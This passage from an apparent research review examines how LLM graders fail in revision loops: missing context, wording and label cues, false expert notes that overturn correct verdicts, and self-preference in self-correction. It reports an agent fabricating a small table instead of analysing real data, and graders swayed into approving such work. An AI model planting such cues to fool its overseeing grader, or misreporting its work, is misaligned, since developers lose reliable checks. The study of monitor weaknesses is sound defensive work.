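The uninformed grader lacked different things in each task. For instruction following it saw only the response, and for arithmetic it saw the worked solution without the problem. For factual questions it saw the question and answer but not the supporting facts. The experiment also included a perfect defect list based on the correct result and a control in which the generator was told only to revise. The table shows the share of constraints met or answers right:

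| | Instruction following | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed grader | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed grader | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise" with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect defect list | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the uninformed reports led the generators to break 331 constraints and fix 90. When simply told to revise, the generators broke 56 and fixed 98. The grader had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. The generators broke the other 146, which the grader hadn't mentioned, while changing something else.

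The uninformed loop fixed about a third of the failed constraints and broke about 24% of those already met. By the earlier break-even rule, a loop with those rates would lower accuracy whenever the starting accuracy is above roughly 59%, and these responses started at 84%.

With the uninformed grader, more rounds made the loss worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With an informed grader, the share rose by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2. Acting only on the uninformed grader's most severe complaint reduced the first-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

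Few developers would hide the whole request from a grader, but some might show it the user's message without the system prompt, where a company often puts its own rules about format and content. The researchers imitated this mistake by having a model rewrite each request without its constraints, then showing the grader the rewritten request and the response. When the generators revised their responses using the grader's reports, they broke 66 constraints and fixed 28. The share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points, whereas it rose by 5.9 points when the generators were told to revise without a report. Two repeats gave almost the same loss.

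Partial information was much better than none. A grader that saw a random 63% of the constraints produced a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 when it saw them all, though the comparison is not exact because the two sets of constraints had different formats. Partial information may help because a grader with a few real requirements to check is less likely to invent others.

The informed grader had a small advantage over "revise", gaining 3.8 points on all 1,080 responses compared with 2.5. On the subset of 300, "revise" did slightly better in the first round. These results are less surprising given that even an informed grader wrongly flagged about half of the constraints that were already met. Asking the grader whether the response satisfied every constraint, and not just whether it was good, reduced false alarms but did not improve the revised responses. Replacing the written report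 with a score from 1 to 5 gained 3.6 points, less than sending no report.

The uninformed grader was realistic for factual questions, because many deployed graders see the user's question but not the retrieved documents. Its reports lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.7 points. Telling Llama to revise without a report lowered it by 3.0 points, so the experiment can't show that the reports did more harm than the request alone.

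On arithmetic, by contrast, "revise" alone broke 69 of 265 correct solutions and fixed only 11 of the 35 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction and check its response against it, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. The control also sent every correct solution back for revision, whereas a loop with a grader leaves alone the solutions the grader passes.

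Showing Gemini the arithmetic problem did not make its reports reliable. Only about 20% of its complaints were right, compared with about 12% for random complaints. After these reports, Llama fixed 23 wrong solutions and broke 29 correct ones.

### Does another grader do better?

After the planned experiments, the researchers repeated the loops with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, using 300 items for each task. Uninformed reports again lowered performance on all three tasks, by 9.2 points on instruction following, 7.3 on factual questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. Performance also fell on every task in two further runs. This is good evidence that the harm isn't specific to Gemini, but only Llama and Qwen did the revising, and a frontier model might ignore more of the bad advice.

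When graders had the source material, the results depended much more on the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised performance by 7.1 points on instruction following, 15.7 on factual questions and 5.7 on arithmetic. On the last two tasks, it raised performance more than the perfect defect list did. That list only marked Llama's answers as wrong, while a written report can include an explanation of the mistake or the right answer.

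Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model doing the work for a weaker one. Llama answered about 92% of factual questions correctly in the loop with informed Claude Haiku reports. In a separate experiment without a grader, on 500 questions from the same dataset, it answered 31.6% correctly with no source, 78.0% with half the source and 92.6% with the complete source. Giving the generator the complete source may achieve as much as giving it to the grader, with fewer model calls.

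Critics can do harm on other tasks too. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that adding a language model critic to an automated search for machine-learning models could make the results worse. It recommends that developers run the same search without the critic, at the budget they plan to use, before trusting the critic's advice.

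## How easily do cues and wording change a grader's verdict?

A grader's verdict can change even when the output and the source material stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", while the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. After 20 trials with each prompt, the most common verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 pairings of grader and question.

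Some of that could be chance, because a grader doesn't always give the same verdict on the same question. In a larger test of 29 questions, with 50 trials each, an average of 13.6% of trials went against the grader's most common verdict. But the majority verdict from 20 trials matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 97% of the time. If the ten questions were typical, chance alone should have changed only about one of the 20 results.

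The two answers to each question were close in quality, so wording probably matters less when one answer is clearly better. Turning off random sampling reduced disagreement between trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even when repeated trials agree, the verdict can still depend on the wording.

The order and length of answers can also affect a grader's verdict. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 59%, which could be chance. Yagubyan attributes the higher figure to a preference for the first answer, but GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so it may have preferred its own work. Showing every pair in both orders would separate the two explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which graders favoured longer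 answers regardless of quality, so its own experiment on factual questions compared only answers of similar length.

### Labels for authors and dates

That experiment tested cues, which are text that hints at a verdict but is no evidence for it. Six graders chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers added made-up labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one text and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked again, keeping the texts in the same order.

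The table shows the results for 100 pairs of stories. The shift is the first story's win rate with the favoured label minus its win rate with the other label, in percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the shift shows.

| Grader | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Reasons that mention education |
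|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

These models are old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. Source labels mattered more. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points towards an expert over an unknown source, compared with 7 points for an ordinary human author. *The Silent Judge* (2025), by three of the same researchers, had already found that graders favour experts over other people, and people over models.

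Trusting an expert or a recent answer can be reasonable on a factual question, but a story's date is weak evidence of its quality. The graders almost never gave the date as a reason for preferring a story. But on factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, while four other graders never did.

A grader can also mention a cue that has little effect on its verdict. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. A developer therefore can't rely on a grader's explanations to find out which cues affect it.

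### Stated consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders become more lenient when their verdicts have consequences for the model that wrote the output. Three open-weight graders marked 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included harmless answers, refusals, borderline cases and openly harmful content. The researchers added a short notice to the prompt saying that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

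The notice about deployment had the largest reported effect. With it, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 23.3% of the borderline responses to one set of harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 33.1% without it. The researchers had expected the notice to make graders stricter, since a mistake could affect millions of people.

Most effects were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses marked unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the grader and the notice, but the averages in their detailed tables are only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The average drop was 2.7 points on HarmBench and about half a point on WildGuard, their two main sets of harmful requests.

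DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Gupta and colleagues searched this text for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that the influence is invisible. The lack of matches is suspicious because the search terms include ordinary words like "production" and "consequence", which should sometimes appear in reasoning about harmful requests, so the search may not have worked. The tables also contain only about 3,460 judgments by this model with a notice. Even a working keyword search can miss a paraphrase.

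### A false note from an expert

The graders in the experiments above worked from text alone. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader is harder to sway when it can check the result with tools. They gave four graders the full record of each agent's run, along with tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. The tasks came from five datasets. Three were from AJ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues had used to compare graders with and without tools, and the other two covered command-line tasks and software fixes. Independent checks had established which runs succeeded.

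Each grader judged about 980 runs three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with an added note that contradicted that verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had reviewed the run. If the grader had passed the run, the expert had "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the grader had failed it, the expert had found all requirements met. The expert was invented, and the note's conclusion was wrong whenever the grader's original verdict was correct.

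| Grader | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with only the false notes | Accuracy with all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

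Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate grader without notes but the least accurate when given false ones. Brown and colleagues report that false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus 4.7's rate averaged with each dataset counted equally. On single datasets, the share overturned ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3 on databases, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, of which 36 were overturned.

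All four graders changed their verdict more often when the note was right than when it was wrong. The evidence they gathered may have helped them resist false notes, or their wrong verdicts may have been less firm to begin with. Sonnet 4.6 had written the trajectories for the command-line tasks and software fixes, so a preference for its own work could partly explain its resistance there.

The Claude models gave up correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for more turns, while the two open-weight models did so less often in their longer runs. This doesn't show that investigating more caused the Claude models to give up correct verdicts, because difficult cases may take more turns and also leave more room for doubt.

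Even a weak note, whose supposed writer admitted "I only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished, overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts. The confident expert's note overturned 31%. Both averages give each combination of grader and dataset equal weight.

### What makes a note influential?

To find out which parts of the note mattered, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error. The grader marked each type as present or absent, first without a note and then with one that named all the types. The table shows the share of initially unmarked types that the grader marked after seeing the note. For example, if it marked two of seven types at first and two more after seeing the note, the figure would be two out of five, or 40%.

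| Feature of the note | Share of remaining error types newly marked |
|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present: 65%; asks the grader to check for them: 22% |
| Confidence | "definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier model grader: 38% |
| Placement | End of the system prompt: 77%; user message after the trajectory: 66%; assistant message after the trajectory: 43% |

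The other wording differed between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Nobody established which errors were present, and a request to check can help a grader find an error it had missed, so some of the new marks may be correct. But the source or confidence of the note doesn't change which errors are present, so these comparisons do show undue influence.

This experiment tested only one grader, but its results are relevant to retry loops, where the earlier verdict usually comes from another model. The grader gave a model's verdict less weight than a human expert's, yet still marked more than a third of the remaining error types. Repeating the note 25 times throughout the trajectory had no more effect than adding it once at the end.

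### Do cues make graders stricter or more lenient?

False notes that a run had failed usually did more damage than false notes that it had succeeded:

| Dataset | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that software fixes are different because these trajectories often contain passing tests, which are hard for a grader to dismiss. They also suspect that the models may have seen this public benchmark in training.

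Gupta and colleagues' notices had the opposite effect, making graders more lenient. The two results are compatible because Brown's note makes a claim about whether a particular output is correct, and the grader can agree by finding a fault. A notice about retraining gives the grader nothing to look for in the output.

The experiments also measure different things. Brown and colleagues used graders with tools on agent tasks and counted only verdicts that had initially been correct. Gupta and colleagues used older graders without tools to assess safety, and measured the net change over all responses. Neither study shows that graders are generally too strict or too lenient, so developers would do better to test the cues in their own prompts.

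### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each grader's investigation with and without the note and classify what had gone wrong. The most common problem for the Claude graders was over-trust, which accounted for 67% to 75% of the correct verdicts they gave up. The grader found the right answer and then adopted the verdict in the note. (The paper's tables list Opus 4.7, but its text twice names Opus 4.6 in connection with this analysis.)

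In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note giving an expert's judgment, the grader confirmed all 200 records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records but failed the run, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

In other cases, the grader invented a reason to agree with the note. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one grader failed the run on the grounds that the official check would probably look in a different folder. The commands the grader had run showed that the agent had used the right folder.

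Graders also stopped investigating too soon. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note saying the work was complete, the grader made 30 tool calls, found the real data and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 calls, never counted the real records and rated the work 95% complete.

Open-weight graders had a more even mix of the three problems. The classification is rough. Three people labelled 97 of the overturned verdicts and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The models agreed with the human majority on 74% of cases, but counted 26 inventions, compared with 9 by the human majority.

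In the database case, the grader openly credited the expert. In another case, an agent's answer cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote without writing out the address. The grader accepted the footnote as a reference to the page without the note, but treated the missing address as a failure with it. Someone who read only the grader's explanation, which gave the missing address as the reason, might never suspect that the note had affected the verdict.

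### Can instructions protect the grader?

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6. The simplest was a line in the prompt warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable and telling the grader to reach its own conclusion. The last column shows how much accuracy would change on net if 75% of first verdicts were correct and a note contradicted every verdict.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in accuracy |
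|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 points |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% | −0.8 points |
| Guidance drawn from the grader's past runs | 8% | 13% | −2.8 points |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% | −4.8 points |
| Evidence required for each criterion | 16% | 19% | −7.3 points |

(Without a safeguard, these tests gave 18%, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier table, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

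The warning worked best, although it removed more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback, but in the hypothetical case the loss is acceptable because correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by three to one. Requiring evidence made the result worse because it prevented few errors and lost many corrections.

Only about a third of the four graders' corrections came from better investigation. In one case, a website blocked the grader, which then found an archived copy of the page showing that the agent's claim was false. The other corrections came from rereading the same evidence or trusting a note that happened to be right.

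The warning and the guidance may also work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote them knowing what kind of cue to expect. Leaving the note out avoids the problem. Three of the four graders were much more accurate with no notes than with all the notes, and Sonnet 4.6 was about as accurate either way.

### Explanations that come with the answer

A generator often explains its answer, and that explanation can work as a cue. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 graders on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The graders saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, with or without a supporting explanation.

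An ordinary explanation led graders to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, which lowered average recall from 42.4% to 29.7% and the false-alarm rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would barely notice the drop in recall. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as an ordinary explanation.

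Graders accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Extra length alone can't explain this, because generic text with no specific support for the answer made graders slightly stricter.

Two newer models were exceptions. With a plain explanation, recall rose from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Luna accepted more wrong answers on a second dataset. The effect may also be weaker outside image questions. In Li's study of coding agents, graders did not accept significantly more bad fixes when they saw the agent's closing message.

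Telling graders to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before judging, improved average recall, but the benefit varied by model. The conservative instruction raised recall by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

In a revision loop, the lower false-alarm rate can outweigh the loss of recall. As in the earlier example, suppose the generator repairs half of the wrong answers sent back to it and breaks 40% of the right ones. With Cai and colleagues' average rates for plain explanations, a round that starts at 50% accuracy gains 4.9 points instead of 5.9. At 90%, it loses 3.1 points instead of 6.3. These graders raise so many false alarms that making them more lenient helps when most answers are already right.

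### Passing verdicts and explanations around a loop

In a loop that stops as soon as an output passes, every output in the second round follows a failed attempt. If the grader's input includes this history, it always contains a negative verdict, even if the generator has since fixed the problem.

If this history had the same effect as the notes had on Sonnet 4.6, it would overturn 11% of the passes for right outputs and 33% of the passes for wrong ones. The earlier example grader's recall would then rise from 60% to 73%, but its false-alarm rate would double from 10% to 20%. With the same generator, the break-even accuracy would fall from 88.2% to 82.1%. The real effect may be smaller, because a model's verdict swayed Sonnet less than an expert's did.

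Earlier findings can still be useful, because the grader should check whether the generator fixed the reported defects. The experiment on wording suggests presenting these findings as things to check. In the shop example, "check whether the reply offers cash after 30 days" should bias the grader less than "the reply was rejected for offering cash after 30 days". Showing the grader a score could also bias it, and Brown and colleagues cite work in which a reference score influenced the grader's own.

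In a panel, a grader that sees another's verdict may repeat its mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between graders that judged separately. Seeing that an output passed a quick first check can also make a better grader too lenient.

Developers can leave the generator's justification out of the grader's prompt unless the justification is part of the work, as in a mathematical proof. Anthropic's "outcomes" feature already leaves it out, while Claude Code's goal checker does not. The generator or an outsider can also plant cues deliberately, so developers should not trust any text that either of them can write.

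To measure a cue's influence, a developer can run the grader on the same outputs with the cue, without it and with its direction reversed. Each condition needs several runs per output because some verdicts change by chance. The developer needs to know which outputs are right only to find out whether the cue helps or harms the grading.

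## Can a model catch its own errors, or those of a similar model?

Even a grader that sees no misleading cues may have the same weaknesses as the generator. The extreme case is a model that grades its own output, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works.

### Self-Refine and its critics

Self-Refine was the main evidence that a model can catch its own errors. On sentiment reversal (rewriting a text to express the opposite opinion), Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 21.6 points for GPT-3.5, 31.8 for ChatGPT and 32.4 for GPT-4. On mathematics, the gains were only 0 to 0.2 points.

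These gains are on different scales. The maths score is the share of problems solved, while the sentiment and dialogue scores are how often a judge preferred each version. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies and lost 25.4%, which Madaan and colleagues count as a gain of 49.2 points. This shows that the judge preferred the revised replies, but it doesn't show that the first replies contained errors.

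The critique did seem to matter, though. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. In mathematics, poor critique limited the gain, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that other reported gains depended on this kind of outside help. Earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil a correct answer. The table shows accuracy with and without the answer key:

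| Model and task | First answer | Up to two rounds, with answer key | One round, no answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

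The common-sense questions have five options each. A program that picked at random from the remaining options each time it was told "wrong" would fix half of the errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%, only 1.8 points below the 89.7%.

Without the answer key, all the models Huang and colleagues tested lost accuracy, but some losses were small. GPT-4 Turbo lost 0.5 to 3.5 points on maths, depending on the prompt and the number of rounds. That is one to seven questions out of 200, which could be chance. Llama 2's drop from 62.0% to 36.5% is too large to be chance.

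Huang and colleagues also found that self-correction can look useful when the first prompt leaves out requirements. One Self-Refine task was to write text containing up to 30 given concepts. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 in their rerun. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 while using seven model calls instead of one.

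In 2024, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* sorted the conflicting results by task and type of feedback. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give on its own answers. Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or when they had been fine-tuned on large datasets, often of more than 100,000 examples.

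The survey also found exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. But the survey mainly covers papers up to May 2024, before the wide use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### What newer models do

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, partly because its tasks were chosen as ones that might suit self-correction. In one, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. The others included difficult reasoning tasks from the BBEH benchmark and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

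The paper gives helpful and harmful changes as shares of all questions. Converted to correction and corruption rates, they are:

| Model | Formulas: wrong answers fixed | Formulas: right answers broken | BBEH, open-ended: fixed | BBEH, open-ended: broken | Expert questions: fixed | Expert questions: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% | 12% | 77% |
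| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 22% | 7% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions.)

On the formulas, self-correction works very well. The models fixed at least half of their errors and rarely broke a right answer.

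On the expert questions, however, accuracy rose for every model. Four of the five still abandoned more than half of their right answers, and they gained only because they started with so few to lose, at 9.5% to 16.5% accuracy. Random guessing scores 20% on five-option questions, so a model that starts this low can gain by changing its answers. The study didn't compare revision with a fresh attempt, which might have produced the same gain.

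Self-correction can also fail when answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested several self-correction methods on tasks that included the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Anyone can check a solution by doing the calculation. But after one round of Self-Refine, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had fixed 5 of its 15 wrong answers and made 37 of its 83 right answers wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini fixed 11 of its 13 wrong answers and made 11 of its 85 right answers wrong.

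Some of these losses may be formatting errors. With another method, which uses a checklist, o3-mini's score on the same puzzles fell from 86.7% to zero, which is hard to explain as bad reasoning. Averaged over five tasks, Self-Refine lowered accuracy from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. But Liu and Meng found that o3-mini gained 3.4 points on other tasks.

Rahmani, Wan and colleagues did better by having the model restate the problem as a list of quantities and constraints, then solve it again with that list. The model doesn't criticise its first answer. This method raised the average to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

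The broadest recent study is *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which covers 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. These are some of the detailed counts:

| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
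| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, maths | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | −0.3 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, cause and effect | 213 of 805 | 49 of 1,441 | +7.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | −1.1 points |

The largest gain, by Llama 3.1 8B, is the least convincing because the model started at only 17.4%, far below its normal score on these maths problems. The second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first prompt or answer format.

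The results for Phi, a reasoning model, also need careful interpretation. About half of its first attempts at the maths problems reached the reasoning length limit before finishing. A second pass allowed more reasoning, which could improve the answers even if the model never detected an error.

The wording of the instruction also affected accuracy. All five instructions tested on the reading questions lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to change the answer increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

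Other models rarely change their answers. OLMo-3-7B was asked to keep or change each of its maths answers. It kept all 1,301 that the software could read, although 768 were wrong. It explicitly chose to keep the answer in 869 cases, and a missing decision also counted as "keep".

More rounds of self-correction don't reliably help. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) ran up to five rounds with mostly small models. Free-text answers improved in the first round or two, then levelled off or got worse as the models replaced right answers with wrong ones. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the models seldom changed their answers.

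### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Stronger models may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to repair. Li calls this the error depth hypothesis in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*.

The main evidence comes from three older models on 500 grade-school maths problems. The table counts only problems that each model first got wrong:

| Model | Accuracy before correction | Errors the model recognised | Errors fixed in one try | Errors fixed within three rounds |
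|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 114 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 90 of 148 |

The comparison after one try is weak evidence, because DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's rate if it had fixed three more errors. The results after three rounds are much stronger evidence, because DeepSeek fixed 20% of its errors while the other two models fixed more than 60%.

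But this doesn't show that DeepSeek's errors were deeper in Li's sense. The models failed on different problems, and the few that DeepSeek missed were probably harder. A few mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since correcting errors wouldn't change a right answer to the wrong one listed in the key.

Li's evidence about the kinds of error is also weak, because each model classified its own errors and nobody checked the labels. According to those labels, DeepSeek's errors were mostly in logic or in understanding the problem, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors. DeepSeek's figures also can't cover all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to the reported 44%.

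Newer results are mixed. On the open-ended BBEH tasks, Gemini Pro had the highest accuracy and fixed the smallest share of its errors, as the hypothesis predicts. On the multiple-choice version, it fixed 25% of its errors, a larger share than three of the four weaker models fixed, and on the logical formulas it fixed all of its errors. The hypothesis is plausible, but a model's strength alone doesn't predict what share of its errors it can fix.

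Li's experiment retried only wrong answers, so it did not measure how many right answers each model would have changed to wrong ones. It does show that recognising an error and fixing it are different abilities. Claude recognised only 15 of its errors but fixed 43 when asked to check its work, probably because solving a problem again can correct a slip the model didn't detect.

### Missing knowledge

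Solving a problem again can't help if the model never knew the fact it needs. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to tell models which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its maths errors in up to two rounds. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it had no access to documents and fixed only 3 of 74 errors. GPT-4 fixed 4 of 9 maths errors and 10 of 51 on HotpotQA.

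The HotpotQA test had only 100 questions and required an exact match with the reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. Still, one would expect this gap if many of the models' errors came from missing facts.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation but don't prove it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 55% to 82% of answers to the expert questions were wrong both before and after revision. These questions also require difficult reasoning, so it's unclear how many failures were due to missing knowledge.

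### Do models prefer their own text?

A model might also miss its own errors because it favours its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested for this preference using news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. If two models compared their summaries by the same standard, the rates at which each preferred its own would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

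The models could also partly recognise their own work. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries also grew. The researchers take this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but they acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

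A strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so its preference for them isn't always a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from justified preference by using questions with known answers and looking at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

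Both figures can be true because this model was rarely the one that was wrong. The 86% matters more for a retry loop, which is meant to catch the cases where the model was wrong.

But even the 86% may not be due to favouritism. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may make the same mistake when it grades, and would then prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader favours its own wrong answer no more often than the other model's, the preference comes from its difficulty with the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

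Most of the apparent bias disappeared. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better one. For another model's inferior answers, the figure was only 6.8 points lower. According to the paper's introduction, the grader's uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lose statistical significance. (The abstract uses the same 89.6% for the effects that remain significant, so the overall figure is unclear.)

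The remaining bias was larger in bigger models from the same family. On AlpacaEval, it was about zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. A panel of three other models decided which answers were worse, so some of the measured bias may be disagreement with the panel about quality.

The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning reduced bias once they controlled for difficulty. Both could be right if reasoning helps a grader solve the question, making it less likely to accept any model's wrong answer.

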